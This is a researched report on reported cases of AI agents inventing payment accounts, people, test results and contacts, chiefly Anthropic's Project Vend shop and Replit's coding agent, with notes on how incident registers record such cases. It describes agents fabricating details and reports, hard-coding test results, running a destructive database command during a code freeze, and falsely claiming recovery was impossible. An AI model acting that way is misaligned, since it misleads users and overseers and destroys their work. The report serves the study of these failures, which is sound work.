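# Reported cases of AI agents inventing payment details, user records, figures and contacts

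## What counts as an invented detail, and how reliable are the reports?

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more of it) that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as email, a browser or a database. Some agents have made up information that they needed for a task but did not have. In 2025 a shop-running agent told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and a coding agent filled a database with fictional people. Other agents have written to email addresses that belonged to nobody and quoted results that nobody had measured. A related problem occurs in commissioned reports, where people have used AI assistants and then signed texts containing false references.

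### Agents, assistants and what they work with

An AI assistant gives a person a draft or an answer, and the person decides what to do with it. That person has a chance to catch a wrong address in a draft before sending it, whereas an agent sends the message itself.

Product labels are a poor guide to whether a system is an assistant or an agent. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) calls the software an "assistant", but according to its user it changed code against his instructions and wiped a live database, which makes it an agent. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, reserve the term "agent" for systems that have demonstrably carried out consequential work over several steps through tools, permissions or delegated authority. They do not count a system as an agent just because it has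 access to tools or is marketed as "agentic".

A language model on its own only produces text. A tool is a function that other software runs for the model. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as "send email" with a recipient, a subject and a body, and the software executes it and returns the result to the model as text. Because the request has a field for the recipient, the model must either put something in that field or not make the request.

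In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's write-up, *Project Vend*, includes part of the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation starts. According to the prompt, the model owned a vending machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also had slots for facts the job required, including the agent's name and email address, the location of the stock and the hourly fee for human help. The agent had tools to search the web, write emails, talk to customers on the chat service Slack and change prices at the checkout.

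The shop agent could also keep notes. It needed them because a month of shopkeeping would have overflowed its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. These memory notes, which an agent saves to read later, held things like current balances and projected cash flow. The model has no access to information that isn't in its system prompt, notes or recent messages and that it can't get with a tool. So an input can be missing because nobody supplied it, or because it dropped out of the context window without being saved in the notes, and a customer can't tell which happened.

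### What an invented detail is

An invented detail is a specific value (an account, name, address, number or reference) that the system produced without a source and presented as real. The missing input is the information that the task needed and the system did not have.

A detail counts as invented if it has no source and the agent presents it as real. An agent that copies an old address from an out-of-date file has made an error, but it hasn't invented the address. An agent that enters a made-up value and marks it for later replacement has used a placeholder, which is common in programming. The placeholder becomes an invented detail if it goes out unmarked. A guessed address that happens to work is still invented, though probably nobody will ever find out.

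Suppose a person tells an agent to email the head of programmes at a charity and gives no address. The agent has four options.

| What the agent does | What happens to the message | What the person reads in the agent's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looks the address up on the charity's website | It arrives | "I emailed the head of programmes." |
| Asks the person for the address | It waits for an answer | "Which address should I use?" |
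| Leaves the mail unsent | Nothing goes out | "Not sent: I have no address." |
| Writes a plausible address | It bounces, reaches a stranger or, with luck, arrives | "I emailed the head of programmes." |

The first and last rows end in the same sentence. A plausible address is easy to produce, since most organisations build theirs from a person's name and the organisation's web domain, and an agent can often find both. The email tool accepts any correctly formatted address and reports that the message was sent. If the message bounces, the notice arrives later, in an inbox the agent may never open again. So when an agent writes its report, it has the same confirmation whether it guessed the address or looked it up. (Anthropic notes that the email tool in the shop test could not send real mail at all, so a confirmation there would have meant even less.) The two cautious options produce reports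 that read like unfinished work, so someone who judged agents by their reports alone would rank the one that guessed above the one that asked.

The sources usually call false content from a language model "hallucination", a term that covers both wrongly recalled facts and invented details. For example, a model may give the wrong year for a treaty between two countries. The right year appears in many texts, so a model with better recall would get it right, and anyone can check the answer. An invented detail belongs to one task, such as the address for a particular email or the account into which a particular shop's customers should pay. Better recall does not help with a value that was never in the training text. The model has to get it from a person, a file or a lookup, and answering from memory is an error even if the answer happens to be right.

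False references are a borderline case. A model that gives a real study the wrong year has recalled a public fact incorrectly. But a study with believable authors and a believable title that no journal ever published fits the definition of an invented detail, because the model had no source for a claim and made one up.

### Grades of evidence

How much anyone can know about a case depends mostly on who saw the agent's inputs and outputs. A published log or prompt is the best evidence, because readers can check whether the agent was given the information. First-hand accounts from users come next. Users see the outputs as they appear, but usually not the system prompt or the full record of tool requests, and they may be angry or mistaken. A company can normally read the whole log but has a reputation to protect, so its admissions deserve more trust than its reassurances. Press retellings are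 the least reliable, except where the reporter has independently found new information.

Each claim is graded separately, because one document can contain claims with different grades. Project Vend includes part of the actual prompt, which is the best kind of evidence. For the invented payment account, though, Anthropic gives one sentence and no message or log, so that claim rests on the company's statement. The statement is an admission, and there is little reason to doubt it, but outsiders cannot see what the agent had in its context at the time. The source for the coding case also mixes kinds of evidence. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) is a press article, but much of it consists of first-hand posts by Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur whose database it was.

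Atherton and McGregor rank sources differently because their ranking is for a public archive, which needs sources that stay online and that an ordinary reader can follow. They put primary public documents such as court filings and company disclosures first, independent reporting second, specialised or local sources third, and first-hand social media posts fourth, for when a post is the only direct evidence. For working out what an agent lacked, it matters more how close a source is to the agent's inputs and outputs.

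Retelling can distort a case. According to Anthropic, the shop agent took payments through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that it had hallucinated. The technology site Futurism reported that Claude sent money to the wrong Venmo account, which reverses the direction of the payment. According to a newsletter from the business magazine Inc., the researchers gave the agent a Venmo account at the start. The published excerpt of the prompt lists no such account, but the full prompt might. This matters because an agent that never received the account details has a different problem from one that lost or ignored them.

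### The two registers

The AI Incident Database is a public archive run by an organisation called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its model is civil aviation, where authorities archive accidents and near-accidents so that others can learn from them. Anyone may submit a report, and an editor then decides whether it belongs to an existing entry, deserves a new one or falls outside the scope. Atherton and McGregor give five conditions for a new entry:

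- there is a specific event;
- an AI system is identifiable in it;
- that system helped to cause the harm;
- there was harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience;
- at least one source supports the essentials.

The editors do not investigate whether the allegations are true, which is why titles in the database are full of "reportedly".

These conditions exclude a large share of invented details. Atherton and McGregor normally leave out hallucinations that stay within testing or a private draft, and false answers that nobody relied on. A made-up court ruling counts once a lawyer has filed it, but normally doesn't if a colleague catches it before then. The bounced email to the charity would almost certainly not qualify.

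The size of the archive also depends on the work of very few people. The contributor ranking on the AI Incident Database's *About* page, as of July 2026, credits Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, with 902 new incidents. Anonymous submitters together come second with 156, and the next named person has 93. If Atherton took a year off, the number of new incidents would presumably fall, regardless of how AI systems behaved. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* also describes the criteria as adaptive, with a growing set of rules, so counts from early and recent years are not directly comparable. The current version of the guide, from October 2026, expands the vocabulary for agents but does not require editors to complete the system tags on old entries, so a search by tag may miss earlier agent cases.

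The second register, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body), is almost entirely automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". A small language model discards the AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible harm) and unrelated news. The models then also classify the individual articles, and the event takes the majority label. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles, selected by the reputation of their outlets, and checks whether the event should be merged with any of the ten most similar ones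 already in the monitor. The OECD does not verify the underlying reports.

Language models write the entries on these cases from press reports. The coding case appears in both databases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* lists fabricated test results and fake data that the agent reportedly produced, and gives no motive. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* describes the agent deleting the database and then fabricating data to cover that up. In The Register's account, Lemkin complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data, and the deletion came afterwards. The accusation of a cover-up is therefore his, but the OECD's summary applies it to the deletion instead of the bugs. The OECD's monitor generates each summary once, when the entry is added, so later reporting has no obvious way of correcting it.

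Entries also don't match cases one to one. The monitor collects articles on an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones will probably be listed as a separate event. Project Vend has at least two entries. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos* (2025), from July, mentions the non-existent account. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), from December, covers offices and newsrooms together, and its summary doesn't mention an invention. The AI Incident Database can undercount cases instead, because it groups "variants" (new events with the same system, similar causes and similar harms) under the first reported case. Incident 1152 covers one event with five press reports.

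Invented details are also hard to count because both registers organise their entries around harm. The July shop entry is in the OECD's monitor because the shop lost money. Incident 1152 has a title about destructive commands and lost data, and an automatic classifier has put it under "lack of capability or robustness". Finding the invented details means reading the descriptions, which may leave them out.

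Even an accurate count of incidents would not give a rate, because neither register records how many tasks agents carried out in the same period. Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts as comparative safety rates without such a denominator. They also expect the archive to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to miss much of what happens inside private organisations, which is where an agent's bounced emails would be. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page says that incidents in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset of the total, but also describes an exponential increase. More agents in use or more journalists covering the subject would produce such a rise without any change in how often an agent invents something. The OECD's working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported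 by the media* more cautiously treats its figures as shares of media coverage. The monitor's intake is also uncertain, since the OECD puts it at around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

### What to ask of each case

The registers are still useful for finding cases, and each case then raises four questions: what the agent was missing, what it supplied instead, why it did not stop or ask, and how the invention came to light. What the agent supplied is usually the easiest to establish, since people complain about the false value. Establishing what it was missing takes a prompt or a log, and few cases include either. The evidence for why it did not stop or ask is often only the agent's own explanation. Lemkin said in a video, which Cybernews quotes, that the Replit agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose". The same model generated that admission afterward in reply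 to an angry user, so it is weak evidence of what produced the fake data. The evidence on how inventions come to light is biased, because those that nobody notices never become cases.

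## How did a shop-running agent come to name a payment account that did not exist?

Anthropic's shop was a small refrigerator with some stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic employees shopped there, and Andon Labs staff restocked it. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock and when to reorder. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* includes a chart of the shop's net worth from 13 March to 17 April 2025.

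Customers who took a can from the refrigerator could pay on the spot, but Claudius also took orders for things it didn't have yet. One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and colleagues copied the request. After another employee suggested pre-orders, the agent announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack. Someone who orders by chat has to learn from the shop which Venmo username to pay. Anthropic doesn't say which customers were given the invented account, but it seems most likely to have happened with pre-orders.

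### What Anthropic reports about the account

Anthropic describes the incident in one sentence, in a list of the agent's failings, under the label "Hallucinating important details". That sentence leaves out the account name, the dates, the sums and the number of customers. It also leaves out whether anybody paid, how anyone noticed and how the agent came to stop.

Claudius "received payments via Venmo", so a working account existed and some money reached it. The error lasted "for a time" and affected "customers" in the plural, so it probably involved more than one bad message. It also ended, which means the agent either got the right account details or stopped naming an account.

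The account may have existed, despite what most retellings suggest. Anthropic says the agent hallucinated it, but a made-up username can happen to belong to somebody. A customer who typed in an unused name would have found nobody to pay and would probably have complained. If the name belonged to a stranger, the customer could have paid that stranger and thought the bill was settled.

### What the prompt supplied

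The published part of the system prompt is short enough to go through line by line.

| What the line gives the agent | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- |
| A role: owner of a vending machine, which must make a profit on goods from wholesalers and goes bankrupt below $0 | How customers pay |
| A starting balance | Where the money is held |
| The agent's name and email address | A username or account for receiving payments |
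| The address of its "home office and main inventory" | Nothing to do with payment |
| The address of the vending machine | Nothing to do with payment |
| Capacity: about 10 products per slot, about 30 of each in storage | Nothing to do with payment |
| Andon Labs does physical work for an hourly fee, answers questions for free and has an email address | The names of its staff and where they work |
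| An instruction to be concise | Nothing to do with payment |

The excerpt has a placeholder for the hourly fee the shop pays, but not for the account where the shop receives payments. It also doesn't mention Venmo, the iPad or Slack.

The simulation that came before the shop may help explain this omission. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran an imaginary vending machine whose customers never talked to the agent, so nobody could ask where to pay. A formula worked out each day's sales from the price, the weekday, the weather and the variety on offer, and the agent sent a helper program to collect the cash. The agent used an account number only when ordering stock, putting it in emails so the wholesaler could charge it. Anthropic presents the office shop as the next step after this simulation. If the prompt carried over from it, a missing payment account would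 be a natural oversight, since real customers on Slack were new.

However, the full prompt was probably longer. The published lines belong to a block named "BASIC_INFO", which suggests that there were other blocks. Anthropic also says it told Claudius things that aren't in the excerpt, such as that the shop needn't stick to ordinary office snacks. It is therefore only an inference that the agent never had the account.

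If nobody gave the agent the account details at the start, it made them up when a customer asked. The error would then have ended when somebody supplied the real ones, which fits the phrase "for a time".

The Inc. newsletter claims that the researchers provided an account at the start, which might mean it was in the system prompt. An agent normally has its system prompt in context at every step, however long it runs, so forgetting would be a poor explanation if the account was there. In that case, the model would have written a false account with the real one in its context. That is possible, but it would be a stranger failure than making up a detail it lacked.

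A third possibility is that somebody gave Claudius the account in a message that dropped out of the context window before the agent saved the account in its notes. In the simulation, the agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history. Anthropic gives no figure for the office shop but calls learning and memory "substantial challenges" in this phase. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between breakdowns in the simulation and the moment when the context window filled up. That counts against blaming memory for everything, but their breakdowns were things like misreading delivery schedules or getting stuck in loops, and one lost username would hardly show up among them.

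A later shop provides a clear case of an agent failing to use information it had stored. Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco in 2026 under an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts. The policy was in Luna's records all along, but Luna didn't check them until Andon Labs told it to.

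An employee's prank is an unlikely source of the false account name, because Anthropic can read the messages and attributes the account to Claudius. Anthropic's employees did begin trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it, and if one of them had supplied the name, the agent would not have invented it.

Whichever explanation is right, the agent could easily have asked which account to use. Its prompt included the words "you can ask questions for free" and the email address for asking them, and its email tool existed largely for contacting Andon Labs. The offer appears in a sentence about physical labour, so it is less explicit than an instruction to ask when a fact is missing. It still covers a question like "what is our Venmo account?", and the only drawback of asking would have been a delay for the customer.

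Anthropic thinks many of the shop's mistakes were very likely the result of too little "scaffolding", such as careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools. It doesn't apply this diagnosis to the payment account in particular, and nothing it describes would have caught the error. Slack delivers whatever text the agent writes, including a false username.

### How the press changed the story

The version in which Claudius sends money, rather than asking for it, seems to come from The New Yorker. In *What Is Claude?*, a 2026 article about Anthropic, Lewis-Kraus wrote that the agent had cash-flow problems partly because it tended to make payments to a Venmo account it had hallucinated. Landymore's Futurism article, *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known*, repeats the claim while retelling Lewis-Kraus's account of the shop, so the two articles count as one source.

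Lewis-Kraus's version is doubtful because none of the tools Anthropic lists for the first phase could send money. Anthropic said that in the second phase the agent "still" had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a human before purchases. Claudius could at most have asked a person to pay the invented account, and Lewis-Kraus doesn't describe any such request. Anthropic's version, in which customers received the wrong details, would have taken only a Slack message. Lewis-Kraus did visit the company and talk to its staff, so he might have heard about something that Anthropic never published.

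There is also no published evidence of how much the nonexistent account cost the shop. TIME, which saw the research before publication, reported that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the experiment. Anthropic attributes the steepest drop to metal cubes that the agent bought and then sold at a loss. Lewis-Kraus puts the loss from the cubes at 17 per cent of net worth on a single day in April. The whole fall was a little over 20 per cent, so the cubes could explain most of it. Misdirected payments may also have cost the shop money, with profits elsewhere hiding the loss.

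Other outlets said little about the incident. The Decoder mentions it only briefly, as "hallucinated payment details". TIME interviewed members of the project but doesn't mention the account, and instead covers the tungsten cubes and what happened at the end of March.

### Sarah, the contract and the security meeting

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking plans with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for "alternative options for restocking services".

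Lewis-Kraus adds some detail. Customers had complained about unfulfilled orders, and Claudius emailed Andon Labs' management about the "unprofessional language and tone" of an employee who was supposed to be helping. It also said that it had phoned the lab's main office. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that the agent had hallucinated the call and that the lab didn't even have a main office. Claudius then insisted that it had been there in person. In Anthropic's account, it said it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace for the "initial contract signing". That is where the Simpsons live in the cartoon. (TIME printed the number as 732, a reminder that people also get specific values wrong, although TIME had a source and merely miscopied it.)

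These inventions closely match the gaps in the published prompt. It refers to "the kind humans at Andon Labs" without naming any of them, and it gives two addresses for the shop but none for Andon Labs. The agent invented both a name and an address. It could not have got a main office address by asking, because there was no main office. The right answer was that the meeting had never taken place. The phone call is a slightly different case, since Claudius had no telephone tool and could not have made one.

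Overnight Claudius began to write as if it were human. On the morning of 1 April it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

Then Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic security, where it had supposedly learned that somebody had modified it as a joke to believe it was a person. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled employees and went back to running the shop.

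The emails probably reached nobody in security, since the email tool couldn't send real mail. If so, the agent asked for an explanation, received none and then invented one.

An agent can't easily tell true entries in its notes from false ones, so an invented meeting recorded there later looks like a real one. The same could happen to a payment account. If Claudius wrote the false username into its notes after first using it, it would have given every later customer a username that seemed to come from the shop's own records. That would explain why the error lasted, but Anthropic hasn't published the notes from that period.

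Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. It also concedes that parts of the setup were "somewhat deceptive" and that Claudius had discovered some of this. The agent had mistaken Slack for email, and Andon Labs had secretly played the wholesalers. These deceptions could have contributed to the confusion over who was who, but they do less to explain the payment account, because the missing fact was simple and the agent could have messaged people who knew it.

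The simulation had produced a similar collapse without any human customers. In their shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Backlund and Petersson saw the agent assume that an order had arrived before it had. When it acted on that mistake and couldn't stock the machine, it searched for a support team that didn't exist and wrote to an imaginary "Executive Team" about a critical system failure. It then declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee, which it was still paying.

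### Are there other invented payment details?

As of October 2026, there appears to be no other case with a first-hand source in which an agent gave out an invented account number, wallet address, invoice or payment link. The most similar cases come from Andon Labs' later shops. By August 2025, the company had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) includes excerpts from the agents' conversations, so readers can see much more of these cases than of the Venmo incident.

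In one of them, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 invented part of a purchasing system. When a member of Andon Labs asked how it was interacting with Amazon, it described a nonexistent script that logged into the company's account, filled a cart and stopped at the final button for a human to press. Asked for specifics, it gave a tool name, "amz_cart_stager", a list of inputs such as the product code and delivery speed, and the values the tool would return, including a checkout link ID that expired after 15 minutes.

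This comes close to an invented payment link, but the agent only described the field and never gave a customer a link. The questions may also have encouraged the agent. The first assumed that it was somehow operating Amazon, and a later one authorised it to reveal the tool's name and inputs. Still, when the employee threatened to shut it down and asked whether it was completely sure the tool existed, it offered to stop "pre-staging" carts and never admitted that it had made the tool up.

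Another conversation shows more about how a model fills a gap, because it includes some of the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it answers). A customer-facing agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, had claimed that a dedicated team set its prices. Lukas from Andon Labs asked for the team members' names. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it had no actual names, considered "internal placeholder names" and reminded itself not to fabricate real ones. It then sent Lukas four full names, including Alex Martinez and Luis Gomez, as the staff of the pricing team.

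The model had identified the missing input and considered using a placeholder, but it left out the label that would have made the names harmless. No comparable record of reasoning exists for Claudius and its Venmo account, and we can't assume that Claudius reasoned the same way, because the two are different models from different companies.

Andon Labs says that practically all the deception it found consisted of fabricating something to please a customer, but warns that deception is hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness. Most of its agents' false statements looked unintentional to the company, which says they happen when the correct information no longer fits in the context window or the agent forgets to check with a tool. Either could have caused the Venmo error.

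The report also describes an agent that lacked the means to handle a payment and, at least in the excerpt, did not make anything up. Customers wanted refunds, which Andon Labs processed by hand, and its staff hadn't responded for about half an hour. The agent acting as chief executive, a Claude Sonnet 4 model, marked the task as blocked and wrote pages in capital letters about a "nuclear payment apocalypse".

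Less has been published on this point for 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' description of its Stockholm café, where an agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. That was bad judgement, but the agent didn't invent any details. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 fabricated competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers in the simulated shop. The agent didn't need these quotes to place an order. It used them to push the price down, whereas Claudius gained nothing from sending its customers' payments to an account that did not exist.

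## How did a coding agent fill a database with people who did not exist?

Claudius could put a false username only in its messages and notes, but a coding agent can write directly to an app's database, where the details it invents can end up among the real records.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin used such an agent to build an app for his company, SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for founders of subscription-software businesses. The agent came from Replit, a service where users describe the software they want in ordinary language and the agent writes the code, which developers call "vibe coding". According to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin, who doesn't write code himself, posted about the project on X almost every day.

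SaaStr later described the app in two ways. *The brutal truth about "vibe coding" your way to production* describes a database of executive contacts with filters, a map of who knows whom, and automatic "enrichment", which normally means filling in missing facts about a contact from outside sources. *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* describes a matchmaking platform for founders and vice-presidents. The two descriptions are compatible, since a matchmaking app needs records of people to match, and under either one the app depended on many facts about real people.

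### From the first fake people to the empty database

*Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), a post on a security company's blog, gives the most detailed chronology, following Lemkin's X posts date by date. Lemkin started on 10 July. By the 12th he was spending about 80 per cent of his time clicking through the app to check it and describing the bugs to the agent. On Sunday 13 July the app stopped working, and he kept fixing the same faults. That day the agent added fake people to the database and overwrote it without asking.

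In *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, on the technology site Gizmodo, Gil writes that the same events had happened by day four, 13 July. Gil adds that the agent produced fake reports, overwrote the company's actual data with fake entries and created a "parallel, fake algorithm" that made the system appear to work.

Neither Rebholz nor Gil explains what the fake algorithm calculated. It was most likely the algorithm that matched founders with vice-presidents, because Lemkin later said that this algorithm was too complex to debug and that he couldn't trust it even when it seemed to work. A fake matcher could return a list of names with scores without comparing anybody. On the screen it would look like a working one, especially to a user who can't read the code.

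Lemkin complained about made-up data again on 14 July. On 15 July he began to isolate each day's changes to protect the parts that worked. On 16 July the agent wrote that it had been "lazy and deceptive" and had been making up test results with hard-coded data (values typed into the program in advance) instead of using the data the test required.

On 17 July, day eight, Lemkin wrote the post that most reports quote. He said the agent had been covering up bugs all day with "fake data, fake reports" and had lied about the unit test, a small automatic check that one part of a program gives the right result. *Artificial intelligence*, an article that the German technology site heise online translated into English, describes one of the fake reports, which falsely stated that almost all systems were working. The Register and TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*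 both begin their accounts of the trouble with this post. Someone who read only those two articles would think the fake data began a day before the deletion, but it had begun at least four days earlier.

By then Lemkin had also imposed a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. On 18 July he found that the production database, which the live app used, was empty. According to heise online, the agent wrote that it had seen what looked like an empty database, "panicked" and run the command "npm run db:push" without permission. In many projects a command with that name changes the database's structure to match the code, and it can delete tables and their contents. The agent also acknowledged a rule in the project's instruction file, replit.md, that it must make no changes without explicit permission and must always show proposed changes first.

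If the agent's message is accurate, the database already looked empty before the agent ran the command, perhaps because a query had failed or an earlier step had damaged something. The agent would then have reacted to missing rows by changing the database, and some of its inventions may also have come after the rows went missing.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible. Lemkin reported on 19 July that the rollback had worked.

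Gil says the deletion happened on day eight, whereas Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* says Lemkin discovered it on day nine. Gil cites Lemkin's post from Friday 18 July, which is the eighth day counting from 11 July, when Gil says the posts began, but the ninth if the project started on 10 July.

The agent may have deleted the data overnight, late on day eight or early on day nine, and Lemkin discovered it on day nine. Rebholz describes Lemkin working into the early hours, and Lemkin wondered in a post whether Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now". According to Fast Company's report, part of which appears in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he returned to the project after ordering the freeze and found the records gone.

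### Were the 4,000 people made to hide the deletion?

The best-known detail is a database of 4,000 fictional people. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) and the OECD's summary both describe the agent fabricating reports and user data to cover up the deletion. The Cybernews headline lists the wiped database, the 4,000 users and the lies "to cover its tracks".

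The figure comes from a video that Lemkin posted on LinkedIn. The Register lists it without a date among several "other errors" near the end of its article, after its account of the deletion. A reader who assumes the article is chronological will conclude that the agent invented the people after the deletion.

The agent may have invented the 4,000 people before or after the deletion, because Lemkin's video is hard to date. He says in it that he had been vibe coding for 80 hours "last week" and that the agent had lied to him all weekend. Cybernews first reported the video on Monday 21 July, so he probably meant the weekend of 19 and 20 July, just after the deletion. But the agent had also invented people the previous weekend, and the 4,000 could date from then.

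Neither possible date supports the claim that the agent created the 4,000 fake people to cover up the deletion. If it created them on the first weekend, the deletion had not happened yet. If it created them on the second, Lemkin had known about the deletion since Friday and had his data back by Saturday. Fake people did not hide the loss in between either, because he found the database empty, and the agent said yes when he asked whether it had deleted everything.

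Lemkin's post of 17 July tied the fake data to bugs, and *The brutal truth* also says the agent fabricated "replacement data to cover up bugs". The article doesn't say that this data stood in for deleted records, though the word "replacement" could suggest it. It introduces the 4,000 people with "meanwhile" and doesn't say when the agent created them.

He also accused the agent of concealing the deletion. Gil quotes a post in which he says that it "hid and lied about it", and SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* says that the agent tried to conceal what it had done and falsely claimed that recovery was impossible. The false claim about recovery is well documented. Reporters and headline writers seem to have merged the accusations of concealment and of inventing people into a claim that the agent invented the people to hide the deletion.

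### How good is the evidence?

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, and Fortune quotes him admitting that the agent "deleted data from the production database". The claim that the agent invented people is based on Lemkin's account and screenshots. Masad does not mention the invented people in his statements in Fortune, TechTarget or Cybernews.

The Stack also points out that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't see what he asked for just before the agent invented a person. If a user asks for a contacts page without supplying contacts, an agent may take the request to be for a demonstration and fill the page with sample people. Lemkin denies asking for sample data, but a user can prompt an agent to produce it without meaning to.

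SaaStr's later articles are less reliable than the posts from July. The *LIVE Complete Guide* describes nine days of work as a month. It also quotes what it calls the agent's exact message reporting the deletion, but the wording doesn't match the screenshot that heise online quotes. The guide's version begins with "JFC", an abbreviated oath that Lemkin had used in a post on 19 July. The agent may have written several such messages, but more likely the story changed as SaaStr retold it.

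Tom's Hardware took its count of lost records, "1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies", from the agent's own list of what it had destroyed. The plus sign reappears in SaaStr's article, which suggests that SaaStr copied the figure. Lemkin could have checked it against the restored database and never disputed it, but a system that had been making up data for days is a poor source for a count. The count also doesn't distinguish real executives from invented ones. If fake entries from the previous weekend were still in the table, the 1,206 would include them, and the rollback would have restored them too.

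A table that held 1,206 executives on 18 July could not also have held the 4,000 fictional people. They were in a different table or database, they were already gone, or the agent had not created them yet.

In another message, quoted by Fortune, the agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although the project was nine days old. SaaStr may have spent months collecting the contacts, but the agent had no obvious way of knowing that, so its apology may also contain an invented detail.

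The harm was also smaller than the word "production" suggests. According to heise online, Lemkin told his followers that the data was real but the app was a demo. The Stack calls the app a pet project, and *The brutal truth* says it hadn't launched yet. Apparently no customer contacted a fictional executive. Lemkin estimated that he lost about 100 hours of work.

### Why developers make people up

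Programmers routinely invent people when they build software. To test a page that lists contacts, a developer needs records to see whether long names fit, whether the search works and what happens when a phone number is missing. Real contacts are often unsuitable because they are private and the developer may not have permission to use them, so programmers write mock data, which are made-up records in the same format as the real ones.

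Mock data is also useful because its author knows what the answer should be. Suppose an app scores how well a founder and a vice-president suit each other. A developer can invent two people, work out by hand that their score should be 40, and write a unit test that checks whether the scoring code returns 40 for them. The test is honest even though the inputs and expected answer are hard-coded, because the program still has to calculate the score. If the scoring code is also hard-coded to return 40, the test is dishonest, because it passes although the code calculates nothing.

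Programs can also contain fallback data, which appears when the real source doesn't respond. If a request to the database for contacts fails, for example, the program shows a built-in list. This is reasonable if the page labels the list with a notice such as "sample data". Without the notice, a broken connection looks the same as a working one, so someone who tests the app by clicking through it, as Lemkin did, would see a full page of names and move on to the next feature.

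To keep mock data recognisable, programmers usually use names like "Test User" and email addresses ending in example.com, a domain reserved for examples, and put the records in a separate test database. The case Lemkin reported differs from this practice in several ways.

| | Ordinary mock data | What Lemkin and the press reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the made-up people are | In a test database | In the app's only database |
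| What happens to real records | Nothing | The agent wrote fake entries over them |
| How users can tell | By a label, an obvious name or a reserved address | Lemkin noticed, but no account reproduces one of the fake records |
| Where test results come from | The program calculates them | The agent hard-coded them |
| What the user learns | That the page works with sample data | That almost all systems work |

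The location of the fake people is partly Replit's responsibility. At the time, an app on Replit used the same database for previews, tests and live use. Lemkin hadn't realised this, and SaaStr's article about the new release treats it partly as the company's own mistake. An agent that followed the normal habit of adding a few test people would have put them among the real contacts, because it had nowhere else to put them. (Replit has since separated the databases.)

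Sample data is also normal in an early version of an app but a serious fault in the final one. Lemkin built his first prototype within hours. SaaStr's *LIVE Complete Guide* tells beginners that most features in a quick prototype will have fake data, and recommends building one anyway to get a feel for the tools. In Lemkin's project, the same agent used the same database for the prototype and for what he regarded as the production version, and nothing in the database marked when sample people were no longer acceptable.

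Fake records are hard to remove from a live database. A database typically gives each new row an identifier, and often a creation time, whether or not the person exists, so the fictional executive has a record number just as a real one would. To find the invented rows, someone needs a reliable copy of the database from before they were added or has to check each person against outside sources.

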